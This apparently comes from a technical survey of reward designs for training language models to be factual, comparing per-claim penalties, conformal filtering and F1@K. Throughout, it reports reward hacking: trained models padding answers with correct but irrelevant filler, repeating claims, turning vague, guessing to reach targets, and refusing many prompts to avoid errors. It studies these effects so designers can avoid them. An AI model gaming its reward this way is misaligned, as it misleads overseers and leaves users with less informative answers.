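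The timing of the checks also matters. In the 2026 experiment, Wang and colleagues saw the DeepSeek model's answers shrink within a few updates, so a designer who first tests the model after several hundred could miss the change as it happens. Returning to the last version within the limit also helps. The graded-reward model in Chen and colleagues' comparison had lost 23% of its AlpacaEval score, more than twice what the rule allowed. Even a well-designed stopping rule doesn't change the incentive, so the designer may have to choose between an early version with too many errors and a later one with too little content. The final evaluation also needs tests that weren't used to decide when to stop, since otherwise the chosen version will look better than it is.

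A minimum length stops the model from giving empty or one-line answers, but it does little else. With a minimum of three claims for the chemist's biography, the answer most likely to earn the reward would state that she was a chemist, was born in France and taught in Lyon. It would pass 91% of the time and leave out her year of birth and her prize. If the minimum counts words, the model can also meet it with filler or general remarks. Wang and colleagues used a minimum length in 2026, and their models still lost coverage.

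A minimum can also penalize honest abstentions. In the 2026 design, a format failure earns −0.2 and a long answer with false claims earns 0. If a brief "I don't know" falls below the minimum and also earns −0.2, it scores worse than an invented biography. A designer can exempt abstentions from the minimum, but then the model can again avoid detailed answers by abstaining. The exemption is safer on prompts where the designer has already established that the model lacks the knowledge, for example by sampling several answers and finding none correct.

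The remaining option is to replace reinforcement learning with preference training on pairs of answers that are similar in length, so that the examples don't directly teach the model that shorter is better. When Chen and colleagues did this, false claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 53.4%, about a third of the improvement from Binary RAR, and the AlpacaEval score fell by 1.7 points. Matching lengths doesn't prevent vagueness, since a general sentence can be as long as a specific one. Preventing that would also require matching the answers on how much relevant information they contain, which the all-or-nothing reward doesn't measure.

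## Scoring or filtering claims one by one

A designer can score each claim separately instead of failing a whole answer for one wrong claim. A correct claim adds 1 to the reward, a wrong one subtracts a fixed penalty λ, and an answer with no claims scores 0.

### A fixed price for each error

If a claim is correct with probability p, adding it changes the expected reward by p − λ(1 − p). The claim is worth making when this is positive, which means

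$$p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

This condition doesn't depend on how many other claims there are or how reliable they are. It also holds when errors aren't independent, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values.

The table applies the rule to the six claims about the little-known chemist, added in order from most certain (0.99) to least certain (0.50), and compares the rule with two other rewards.

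| Claims made | Chance that the last one is right | All-or-nothing | Factual precision | Per claim, λ = 1 | Per claim, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.960 | 0.980 | 1.92 | 1.84 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.912 | 0.970 | 2.82 | 2.64 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.775 | 0.940 | 3.52 | 3.04 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.543 | 0.892 | 3.92 | 2.84 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.271 | 0.827 | 3.92 | 1.84 |

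With λ = 1, the threshold is 0.50. The biography with the highest expected score makes five claims, and adding the sixth, which has a 50% chance of being correct, leaves that score unchanged. With λ = 3, the threshold is 0.75 and the best biography makes four claims. These thresholds are the same at any length, so adding filler can't make it better to omit the chemist's year of birth, as it can when an all-or-nothing reward grows with the number of claims.

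A verifier's false alarms also do less damage when claims are scored one by one. If it rejects 2% of true claims, a claim that is certain to be true still earns 0.92 on average at λ = 3, whether it is the first claim or the fiftieth. Missed errors matter more. Suppose the verifier also accepts half of all false claims. A claim that is true with probability 0.75 then passes with probability 0.86, so the designer has to raise λ from 3 to about 6 to keep the threshold at 0.75.

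### Choosing the penalty from the harm

λ is the harm of a wrong claim divided by the benefit of a correct one. Luo and colleagues derive the same threshold in these terms. If a correct statement is worth u₁ and a wrong one costs u₂, the best policy is to include statements whose probability of being correct is at least u₂/(u₁ + u₂). A designer could ask the people who will use the answers how many correct details they would give up to avoid one wrong one. If the answer is nine, the threshold is 0.90, and the chemist's biography keeps three claims.

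The penalty can also vary within an answer. A wrong drug dose may do a hundred times more harm than a right one does good, so the threshold for stating a dose would be 0.99. For the year the drug came to market, λ = 1 might be suitable.

Piché, Milios and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can learn self-restraint through iterative self-reflection*, choose a target accuracy ρ and set λ = ρ/(1 − ρ), so that an answer with exactly that accuracy scores 0. Despite its name, the target is a minimum for each claim, so the average accuracy will usually be higher. A target of 0.75 gives λ = 3, and the four claims then kept in the chemist's biography are 94% accurate on average.

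Adding up penalties assumes that each error does separate harm. When one wrong figure invalidates a whole document, such as a tax return, an all-or-nothing reward matches the harm better.

### Why factual precision still favors saying less

Factual precision also scores claims one at a time, but its expected value is the average of the claims' probabilities of being correct. Another claim raises that average only if it is more likely to be correct than the existing claims are on average. The best answer is therefore the single claim most likely to be correct, as under the all-or-nothing reward.

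Precision favors brevity less than an all-or-nothing check does, though. Going from one claim about the chemist to six lowers expected precision by 16 percentage points and the chance of passing an all-or-nothing check by 72. If all claims are equally reliable, expected precision doesn't depend on length, so the model still has no reason to keep detail. Piché and colleagues object to average accuracy as a reward for this reason.

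### Questions with a single answer

Short questions test the threshold most cleanly because each answer contains one claim. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a model +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining, which is the per-claim rule with λ = 1. They also trained versions with other rewards for declining. If declining earns *a*, the model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds (1 + *a*)/2.

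The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, with retrieved documents in the prompt. The share of right answers in the −0.5 and +0.5 rows is derived from the paper's other figures.

| Reward for declining | Chance of being right needed to answer | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 | 0 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
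| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The models behaved roughly as the formula predicts. Raising the reward for declining from 0 to +0.5 should remove answers that are right between 50% and 75% of the time. The model declined on another 9.7% of questions, and right answers made up 63% of the net drop in answers. Raising the reward from −1 to −0.5 should remove answers that are right up to 25% of the time, and right answers made up 17% of the drop. The step from −0.5 to 0 fits less well, because right answers made up 13% of the drop and the formula predicts 25% to 50%. These figures compare separately trained models, so some noise is likely.

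Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for declining. This depends on their score, which is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so declining counts as 0. If declining were worth half a point to the user, the model trained with a reward of +0.5 for declining would score 51.6 and the one trained with 0 would score 49.2. The reward for declining should match what declining is worth to users.

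They also tried to tell the model when to decline. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and, if none was correct, rewarded declining with +1. Adding this to the three-way reward lowered the average score over four benchmarks from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute the drop to the decline labels, which they say describe what the model knew before training and become outdated as it learns.

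The model trained with the three-way reward was also sensibly cautious in another subject. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it declined 2.7% of the time and got 84.6% right, up from 83.0% before training. A model trained on examples labeled "I don't know" declined 91.3% of the same problems.

### Training on answers with many claims

Piché and colleagues applied the additive reward to whole biographies and accounts of historical events, using Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. The training used no outside evidence. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 answers of up to four sentences, split them into claims, and estimated each claim's probability of being true by checking how well it agreed with the other answers. It then wrote 16 more answers with the most likely claims in the prompt, and did this once more. The researchers added a refusal with a score of 0 to the answers and trained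 the model on the scored set.

The table shows their reinforcement-learning runs with λ = 1. The reported reward is then the number of true claims minus the number of false ones, so the reward and the total number of claims together determine both numbers. A refusal counts as zero claims.

| Model and topic | True claims per prompt | False claims per prompt | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, biographies | 6.2 → 6.8 | 7.3 → 0.6 | 1% → 50% |
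| Llama 2, history | 5.3 → 5.4 | 9.3 → 3.4 | 0% → 35% |
| Mistral, biographies | 4.1 → 2.9 | 9.2 → 0.4 | 1% → 71% |
| Mistral, history | 4.0 → 2.9 | 9.2 → 1.3 | 0% → 56% |

Llama 2 kept all its true claims, on average, while refusing a third to a half of the prompts. Mistral lost more than a quarter of its true claims, so the additive reward doesn't guarantee that a model will keep them. Both models started with mostly false claims, which makes it easier to cut errors without losing many true claims.

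The Llama 2 result is also weaker than it looks, because the claims became vaguer. When the trained model did answer, it made about 14 claims per biography, as many as before. But a larger model's rating of their detail fell from about 6 to below 3, and the number of named entities fell by about half. Since vague claims earn the same reward as precise ones, a model limited to four sentences can gain more by replacing risky details with safe generalities than by deleting them.

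The effect was worst where the model knew nothing. Piché and colleagues tested whether the trained models would refuse to write about 30 invented subjects per topic. All of them refused always or nearly always when the subjects were people. But when the subjects were historical events, the Llama 2 version with the highest history reward refused only 20% of the time. They suspect it had over-optimized the reward, which favors less detailed claims when the model is unsure.

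They also trained models using average accuracy as the reward. When Llama 2 wrote biographies, reinforcement learning on this reward reached the same 91% accuracy as the additive reward, but the model made only 1.8 claims per prompt instead of 7.3, mainly because it refused 85% of the time. This is consistent with the argument against ratios, but the two runs also used different search procedures, so the reward may not explain the whole difference in the number of claims.

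Both studies still reward the answer as a whole. With an additive reward, getting one claim right always raises the total by 1 + λ, but the other claims add noise to that signal. One could go further and credit each claim's reward only to the words that state it. Xu and colleagues come close to this with their paragraph rewards, though they didn't measure truth.

### Counting errors without paying for correct claims

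A reward can check every claim and still not be additive. Yin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Financial Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Fine-Grained Knowledge Verification*, trained models to describe financial data from retrieved documents. A verifier split each answer into units with four parts (a company or other entity, a measure, a value and a date) and compared them with the documents. The reward for faithfulness was

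$$r_f=e^{-\eta\,\min(\text{errors},\,\gamma)}$$

where η sets how steeply the reward falls and γ is the number of errors beyond which it stops falling.

Correct units add nothing to the reward here. Up to the cap, each error multiplies the reward by e^(−η), so this is a softened all-or-nothing reward. If e^(−η) is 0.6, adding a claim that is right 90% of the time multiplies the expected reward by 0.96, compared with 0.90 under a strict all-or-nothing reward. Adding an uncertain claim still never raises the expected reward.

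Yin and colleagues therefore averaged this reward with a second one, which was 1 if the answer had at least as many units as the original model's answer and 0 otherwise. The table shows the effect of the second reward. Faithfulness is a judge's score out of 100, and FDD and FDD-ANT are two sets of financial questions.

| Model and test set | Faithfulness: before, errors only, both terms | Units per answer: before, errors only, both terms |
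|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, FDD | 80.0, 83.2, 83.6 | 11.4, 10.3, 11.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, FDD-ANT | 80.5, 81.4, 82.1 | 6.5, 7.0, 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, FDD | 86.5, 89.0, 89.5 | 13.4, 12.0, 13.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, FDD-ANT | 90.2, 91.9, 93.3 | 10.8, 11.2, 12.3 |

Counting only errors cut the content by about a tenth on FDD but not on FDD-ANT. The second term restored the amount of content without hurting faithfulness. But its formula counts wrong units as well as right ones, so a model could in principle reach the minimum by including wrong ones. The financial task is also easier than writing from memory, because the supplied documents contain the facts.

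The same team found that an all-or-nothing reward gave less faithful answers and less stable training than a reward based on the number of errors. Chen and colleagues and Wang and colleagues got different results in their comparisons, but each team used a different graded reward.

### Deleting doubtful claims from a finished answer

A designer can also leave the model alone and delete claims after it has written them. With a confidence score for each claim, the filter could simply use λ/(1 + λ) as its cutoff. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, set the cutoff differently, so that all the remaining claims in an answer are correct with a chosen probability, such as 90%. They use conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns scores into guarantees with the help of examples whose correct answers are known. It works as follows:

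1. The model answers a set of calibration questions, and people mark every claim in the answers as right or wrong.
2. A scoring method rates the model's confidence in each claim. The best one in the paper writes five more answers and counts how many contain the claim.
3. For each question, the procedure finds the lowest cutoff that removes every wrong claim. This depends only on the wrong claim with the highest score.
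4. It ranks these cutoffs and picks one high enough for the target. With 19 questions and a target of 90%, it picks the 18th lowest.
5. On a new question, it deletes the claims that score below this cutoff and merges the rest into a text.

If the new question is of the same kind as the 19 calibration questions, the cutoff it needs is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it has an 18 in 20 (90%) chance of being no higher than the 18th lowest calibration cutoff. This guarantee holds with any scoring method, even a random one, but a poor method needs a higher cutoff and deletes more claims.

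The guarantee is all-or-nothing, and the filter can meet it only by deleting claims. Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge that an empty answer always satisfies it. If every question resembled the one about the chemist, a 90% target would leave three claims and a 95% target two. The filter and a per-claim penalty differ more on long answers. If an answer contains 50 independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, all of them are worth keeping under the per-claim penalty at λ = 3, and about 47 or 48 will be right. A filter that has to leave no errors 90% of the time can keep only two.

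### How much text survives

The loss depends on how well the scores separate right claims from wrong ones. Mohri and Hashimoto tested GPT-4 on 50 questions from each of three datasets and marked the claims by hand. On biographies, filtering raised the share of answers with no errors from about 25% to 80% and removed about half the claims. Most answers lost around half their claims, so the filter wasn't just emptying the hard ones. The error-free share rose by 15 percentage points when the filter removed about a quarter of the claims on Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, and by the same amount when it removed a tenth of the claims on mathematics problems.

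Losses were heavier in later tests that used stricter targets and other scores. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* filtered answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote after several rounds of retrieval. The table gives its results on two sets of questions.

| Target | Natural Questions: claims kept | Answers with any claims | Of those, fully supported | TriviaQA: claims kept | Answers with any claims | Of those, fully supported |
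|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 44.7% | 64.6% | 70.3% | 81.4% | 92.6% | 80.7% |
| 90% | 19.7% | 32.0% | 73.9% | 60.3% | 78.0% | 89.5% |
| 95% | 4.4% | 9.7% | 71.7% | 31.1% | 48.4% | 95.1% |

On TriviaQA, a stricter target left fewer answers, but they were more reliable. On Natural Questions, it removed every claim from most answers, and the remaining answers were hardly more reliable. This may be because the score measured how similar a claim was to documents related to the question, and a false claim can be very similar to a relevant document.

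Because the calibration sets were small, the 95% target required even more filtering. With 30 calibration questions, the procedure has to use the highest of the 30 cutoffs, so a single confident error determines how much it removes from every answer. A larger set would allow a somewhat lower cutoff for the same target.

*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) later improved the method for solutions whose steps depend on one another, where deleting one step can leave the next without support. Its filter accounts for these dependencies, and it kept close to 80% of claims while 90% of outputs were free of errors. But an output can count as error-free even if the filter has removed its conclusion, and only 64% of the error-free outputs contained a correct final answer, which was no better than the baseline.

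Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that small models trained to judge whether a text supports a claim scored claims at least as well as language models did, with less than a hundredth of the computation. They also found that the conformal factuality guarantee breaks down when the questions in use differ from the calibration questions. Because an answer can count as correct even when filtering has left nothing useful in it, they measure how often an answer keeps at least one claim and whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question.

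*Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) extends the filter to agents that choose their own searches and again finds that fewer answers keep any claims when the target is stricter. The meaning of "coverage" is worth checking in this literature. In *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026), it is the share of answers with no false claims left, while a separate "retention ratio" measures how much of the answer is kept.

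### Filtering while the model writes

Luo and colleagues train the model to filter its own claims, a method they call calibration-aware generation. They collect a model's reasoning and answer for each prompt, then check every sentence of the reasoning against web evidence. They label a sentence reliable if the share of its claims that are supported reaches a cutoff, and unreliable otherwise. GPT-5 then rewrites the answer using only the facts in the reliable sentences. The model learns to write the reasoning, the labels and the revised answer in one pass, so it needs no verifier when in use.

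The table shows averages over the same five benchmarks as their test of Binary RAR, with the F1 score split into precision and recall. Recall reaches its maximum of 100% once an answer has the target number of supported claims. The two smaller Qwen models also had a second stage of training, in which they learned from the largest one.

| Model | Factual precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
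| Qwen3-4B | 55.1 → 65.0 | 75.0 → 73.1 | 60.6 → 66.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2 → 69.7 | 79.4 → 76.8 | 65.6 → 70.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 → 72.5 | 79.9 → 78.8 | 67.5 → 73.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9 → 70.4 | 67.7 → 79.0 | 61.5 → 71.8 |

The Qwen models gained about ten points of precision and lost one to three points of recall. Llama's large gain in recall probably has another cause, since it was just as large after training with Binary RAR. Binary RAR changed Qwen3-8B's biographies little in these runs. Precision fell from 30.7% to 29.6%, and recall rose from 65.2% to 66.1%.

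Recall may understate what the answers lost. The Qwen models' answers became 56% to 63% shorter, but recall is capped, so losing supported claims beyond the target number doesn't lower it. If the target is ten, an answer that drops from 25 supported claims to ten still has 100% recall. Some of the deleted text was surely wrong or redundant, but these scores don't measure how much.

The labels affect what the model writes. When Luo and colleagues changed unreliable labels to reliable ones partway through, answers got longer, and the opposite change made them shorter. Training on the revised answers without the labels gave a lower F1 on Qwen3-14B's biographies, 48.1 instead of 54.7. They tried cutoffs from 0.2 to 0.6, and 0.4 to 0.5 gave the best F1. Those cutoffs correspond to a λ of roughly 0.7 to 1 in the additive reward, which would be too low wherever an error does much more harm than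 a correct claim does good.

### Ways that per-claim scores go wrong

Any score summed over claims depends on how the verifier splits the text. The splitter that Piché and colleagues use turns one sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins into six claims, including "Michael Collins is an American" and "Michael Collins was an astronaut". If all the parts are right or wrong together, splitting multiplies the gain and the loss equally, and the threshold stays the same. But the parts often differ in risk. At λ = 3, naming the chemist's doctoral supervisor loses 1.0 on average. Suppose the splitter also extracts "she earned a doctorate" and "she had a supervisor", each 98% certain. The sentence then scores 0.84 on average, although the name is as likely to be wrong as before. The model would score higher still by dropping the name and keeping the two trivial claims.

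Overlapping claims cause a similar problem. At λ = 3, "born in 1902" scores 0.40 on average and "born around the start of the century" scores 0.92, so a biography that includes both scores 1.32 on average for one fact. A designer can reduce this by giving no reward for a claim that follows from another claim in the answer. Filler is harder to remove because it is new and true, and an additive reward has no upper limit, so a model can keep raising its score by adding more.

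The four-part units in the financial study partly protect against vagueness, because a figure without its date isn't a complete unit. But missing dates still made up 55% of the errors that remained after training, even though the documents contained the dates.

A low penalty can reward contradictions. If the model gives 1902 a probability of 0.45 and 1904 a probability of 0.40, both claims clear the threshold at λ = 0.5, and a biography that gives both years has the highest expected reward. This can't happen when λ is at least 1, since two incompatible claims can't both be more likely true than false.

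How well a threshold works depends on the accuracy of the probabilities that the model or filter compares with it. Luo and colleagues show that if an estimate is off by at most ε, the loss per claim is at most (u₁ + u₂)ε, or (1 + λ)ε when a correct claim is worth 1. With an error of 0.3, the loss can reach 0.6 per claim at λ = 1 and 1.2 at λ = 3. The second figure is more than a correct claim is worth. Errors of this size are realistic for small models. The estimates that Piché and colleagues used in training had an average calibration error between 0.25 and 0.30.

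Poor estimates also limit how far a higher penalty can help. When Piché and colleagues raised the target accuracy for Llama 2's biographies from 0.7 to 0.8, which raises λ from 2.3 to 4, refusals rose from 60% to 78% and the remaining biographies shrank from 8.5 claims to 5.2, but accuracy fell from 86.8% to 85.0%. Before raising λ, a designer should check on held-out claims that claims with higher estimates are correct more often.

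## Setting a target for how much to say

An additive reward rises with every safe claim the model adds, however many it has already made. A designer can limit this by setting a target number of correct claims that counts as enough. The usual score of this kind is F1@K, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), along with the LongFact questions. F1@K rewards additional correct claims up to K, whatever they are about.

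### A target of K correct claims

Suppose an answer makes T claims and S of them are supported. Its factual precision is S/T, and its recall at K is

$$R_K=\min\Big(1,\frac{S}{K}\Big)$$

so K supported claims count as full recall. F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two, and an answer with no supported claims scores 0. As long as S is at most K, the formula simplifies to

$$F_1@K=\frac{2S}{T+K}$$

A further claim that passes with probability p adds p to the expected number of supported claims and 1 to the total. It raises the expected score if

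$$p>\frac{S}{T+K}$$

which is half the current score. The table applies this to the biography of the little-known chemist, with K = 6.

| Claims made | Chance that the last one is right | Bar it must clear | Expected F1@6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.283 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.141 | 0.490 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.245 | 0.647 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.323 | 0.752 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.376 | 0.811 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.405 | 0.827 |

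All six claims are worth making, even the name of the doctoral supervisor, which is as likely to be wrong as right. The score is twice the precision the answer would have if it started with K wrong claims. Each new claim makes those K a smaller share of the total, so even a doubtful one can raise the score.

Below the target, the bar is half the current score, so it can't exceed 0.5. F1@K is therefore never stricter there than the additive reward with λ = 1, which is too lenient where errors do serious harm. A designer can make it stricter by using a weighted harmonic mean that favors precision. A common choice is F0.5, which makes the score 1.25S/(T + K/4) and raises the bar to 80% of the current score. With F0.5, the chemist's biography stops at five claims.

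Like a reward for the number of claims, F1@K encourages guessing about unfamiliar subjects unless abstaining also earns something. Suppose K = 6 and the model's two best claims have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 of being correct. Making both earns 0.275 on average, so the model would do better to abstain if abstaining earned 0.3.

Once an answer has K supported claims, recall stays at 1 and the score depends only on precision. Another claim then raises the expected score only if its probability of being supported exceeds roughly the answer's current precision. For an answer that is 90% correct, this threshold rises from 0.47 to about 0.90, so adding doubtful claims no longer helps. Filler, meaning claims that are certain to be supported but useless, still raises the score a little if the answer contains an error. With K = 20, an answer with 20 supported claims out of 25 scores 0.889, and adding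 25 filler claims raises this to 0.947. Filler has a larger effect below the target. An answer with ten claims, all correct, scores 0.667, and adding ten filler claims raises this to 1.

### Choosing K

*VERISCORE* (2024), which introduced the VeriScore checker, sets K for each domain, such as biographies, to the median number of facts extracted from all the tested models' answers. Luo and colleagues use the median number of supported claims, which guarantees that about half the answers in the pool have full recall. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes K as the number of supported facts a user would want, and reports results with K set to 32 for one benchmark and 64 for two others.

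Because K is a median, it depends on which models are in the pool. When Amatya and colleagues computed K for biographies with different pools, it ranged from 5 to 29. The lowest value came from a pool of twelve models, five of which were versions of a model that answers in a few words. The same answers from the untrained model scored 0.442 with K = 5 and 0.331 with K = 29. The six models they compared on biographies ranked in the same order at every K, so the choice of K matters less for comparing finished models than for the scores they get.

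In training, K matters more because it determines which claims are worth the risk. If a model knows only six facts about the chemist and states them all correctly, it scores 1 with K = 6. With K = 20 it scores only 0.46, and adding an invented claim would raise its expected score if the claim had more than a 23% chance of being right. Using one value of K for a whole domain therefore encourages invention wherever there is less to say than usual. It also gives short answers to narrow questions too low a score. If a user asks only for the chemist's year of birth and K is 20, the correct year alone scores 0.095, less than the 0.3 for abstaining.

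*FactAlign* (2024) shows how a high target can work in training. The method labels an answer desirable if its F1@100 is above the model's own average, then trains the model to favor desirable answers. It also labels each sentence by the precision of its claims, which should discourage the model from guessing to reach 100 claims.

Amatya and colleagues tested the published model on 190 prompts. It made about as many claims per answer as the model it started from (45 versus 46), but supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4 and unsupported ones fell from 14.7 to 12.0. When they repeated the training on a smaller model, without the general-purpose data used in the original, the average F1@100 fell from 0.428 to 0.401. Answers got shorter but contained more claims per word, and unsupported claims grew faster than supported ones. With K = 100 and about 30 supported claims out of 46, another claim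 raises the expected score if it has more than a 0.21 chance of being supported, so a model trained on this score alone would gain by adding claims that are usually unsupported.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reject recall at K even for evaluation. They call K a "semi-arbitrary constant" that doesn't reflect how many claims a question calls for, and they report the number of supported claims instead. They also object that recall can exceed 1, but this applies only to versions without the cap. Reporting the raw number is better for evaluation because it also shows content lost above K, but a reward still needs a rule for how much each additional claim is worth.

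### Precision with a bonus for length

The reward that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues use instead has no target. For an answer with F supported claims out of T, it is

$$\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu W$$

The first term is a smoothed version of factual precision. The second rewards detail, adding less for each additional claim. Here λ is the weight on this second term, not a penalty for errors. W is 1 if the untrained model judges the answer to be better than a reference answer it wrote itself, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format earns −1.

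The paper explains the 1 in the denominator only as a way to avoid dividing by zero when an answer has no claims, but it also rewards longer answers. As Amatya and colleagues point out, the term equals precision multiplied by T/(T + 1), so at the same precision an answer with more claims scores higher. An answer with one claim that is certain to be correct scores 0.5, while one with nine such claims scores 0.9 and one with 49 scores 0.98.

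For the chemist's biography, the expected value of this term with one to six claims is 0.495, 0.653, 0.728, 0.752, 0.743 and 0.709, respectively. It peaks at four claims, whereas plain precision is highest with one. A new claim raises the term if its probability of being correct exceeds the term's current value, S/(T + 1) in the earlier notation. This is the same threshold as for F1@K with K = 1, but without the cap.

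The bonus shrinks quickly as answers get longer. In an answer with 40 claims and 70% precision, another equally reliable claim adds about 0.0004 through the 1 in the denominator. The detail term adds less, about 0.0002 when λ is 0.01. The smoothing can therefore stop a model from cutting its answers to a single sentence, but it gives little incentive to lengthen an answer that is already long.

### What each part of the reward did

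Chen, Kulikov and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate the most precise of ten sampled answers to each of 3,000 prompts. They then ran reinforcement learning on another 4,000 prompts with different versions of the reward. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
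|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone improved both factual measures. The model made fewer claims in total, but more of them were correct. However, the answers did worse with the judge, which Chen, Kulikov and colleagues attribute to facts that had little to do with the question.

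Adding the detail term made this worse. The win rate fell to 36.9%, while the number of supported claims rose. Precision also rose, though rewarding quantity would be expected to lower it. When the researchers read the answers, they found more general statements that were correct but less relevant. Such statements are easy to get right, so they raise both precision and the number of supported claims. The detail term is unlikely to explain the whole change, though. Going from 30.0 to 38.3 supported claims adds only 0.0024 to the reward at λ = 0.01, so part of the difference between these two rows may be chance variation between runs.

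In an early experiment, the model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he is an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available. The filler that followed was a long list of correct facts about immigration law. The answer was precise and detailed, but only one of its facts was about Wildes.

Filler increases the reward here, as it does under plain precision, by raising the average. After the first stage of training, answers had about 31 claims, of which 17.5 were supported. Adding one certain claim to such an answer raises the first term of the reward by about 0.014. Adding ten raises it by more than the 0.1 an answer can get for relevance.

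The gain is largest when the model has no information about the subject. In a run without the relevance term, Amatya and colleagues asked the model for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. It produced a disclaimer that it had no information about him, followed by a description of what garden designers do, and scored 0.93 for smoothed precision. A plain "I don't know" contains no supported claims, so it could receive at most 0.1 even under the full reward.

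Despite its small weight, the relevance term raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4%, while reducing precision by 1.6 points and supported claims by one per answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues chose this version, without the detail term, as their main model. That left the smoothing as the only part of the reward that explicitly favored quantity. When they gave the detail term ten times its earlier weight, supported claims rose to 44.2, but the win rate fell below 50% again.

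Controlling length without checking relevance was not enough either. The researchers also trained a model on preference pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 10%, choosing the pair with the largest gap in precision. This model had 67.8% precision and 25.7 supported claims per answer, close to the main model, but won only 37.8% of comparisons.

Even the main model's answers may still have contained some filler. About two fifths of its gain in supported claims came from FACTORY-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, where the number rose from 7.8 to 20.2 per answer. On those prompts, GPT-4o preferred the untrained model's answers slightly more often. Amatya and colleagues did not reproduce the rise in both precision and detail. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on general requests, while the number of supported claims fell on both. But they used about a tenth of the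 training steps and updated only a small set of added weights, so their result is weak evidence about the full method.

Repetition is another way to raise a count. Amatya and colleagues found an answer that said twice, in almost identical words, that a woman was a community leader, and the verifier credited both statements. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, warns that a reward based on the share of false claims can be exploited this way in long answers. Its method groups similar claims, scores one representative from each group, and weights that claim by how closely it matches the answer's sentences. This removes the gain from repetition but doesn't test relevance to the question, so a long, irrelevant passage about garden designers could still receive full weight.

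### Comparing with the original model's answers

In their 2025 experiment with an all-or-nothing reward, Wang and colleagues tried three ways to keep answers informative.

The first was the penalty for low information density, which they used in their main runs. A judge rates how much an answer offers beyond the minimum. A sufficient answer with no extra details loses 0.2, one with some additional relevant information loses 0.1, and a rich and comprehensive one loses nothing. A concise, complete answer therefore loses the full 0.2, which is odd if the user wanted a short answer. The penalty was still too small to keep the models from making far fewer claims.

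For the second, a judge compared the trained model's answer with the original model's, and the trained model earned a reward of 1 if its answer was more informative. This did not meaningfully increase the number of claims. The judge was supposed to ignore accuracy, but Wang and colleagues suspect that it kept preferring the shorter, more accurate answers because the original ones contained so many errors. Comparing answers with the original model's did help Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, but they compared general quality and added a graded reward for precision.

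The third divided the number of claims by the number in the original model's answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. It made answers longer late in training but led to the lowest accuracy on all three benchmarks. Training was more stable and answers were shorter with the other two.

The ratio counts wrong claims as well as right ones, which is a problem when the reward is all-or-nothing. Once an answer contains one error, further errors don't lower the reward, and each one raises the ratio. The minimum that Yin and colleagues set for financial answers had the same flaw but did no harm, probably in part because each additional error still lowered the reward until the penalty reached a cap. A designer who uses the ratio should at least count only supported claims.

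Wang and colleagues conclude that none of the three fully resolves the conflict, and that the choice among them depends on whether an application needs accuracy more than detail.

### Using the model's own knowledge as the target

Li and colleagues set a separate target for each question, based on what the model can already say correctly. They prepare it before reinforcement learning starts:

1. The untrained model answers the question eight times.
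2. A smaller model extracts the claims from all eight answers.
3. A verifier checks each claim against Wikipedia.
4. The supported claims, without duplicates and unimportant details, become the list of facts for that question.

For the 14-billion-parameter model, this left an average of 11 facts per question out of 38 correct claims. During training, another model marks each listed fact as stated, contradicted or missing. The recall reward is the share of listed facts that the answer states. The precision reward is the number of listed facts stated, divided by the number either stated or contradicted. Because an answer can contain claims outside the list, a third reward averages the estimated truth of all its claims. The estimates come from a model trained on the verified claims, so training requires no searches.

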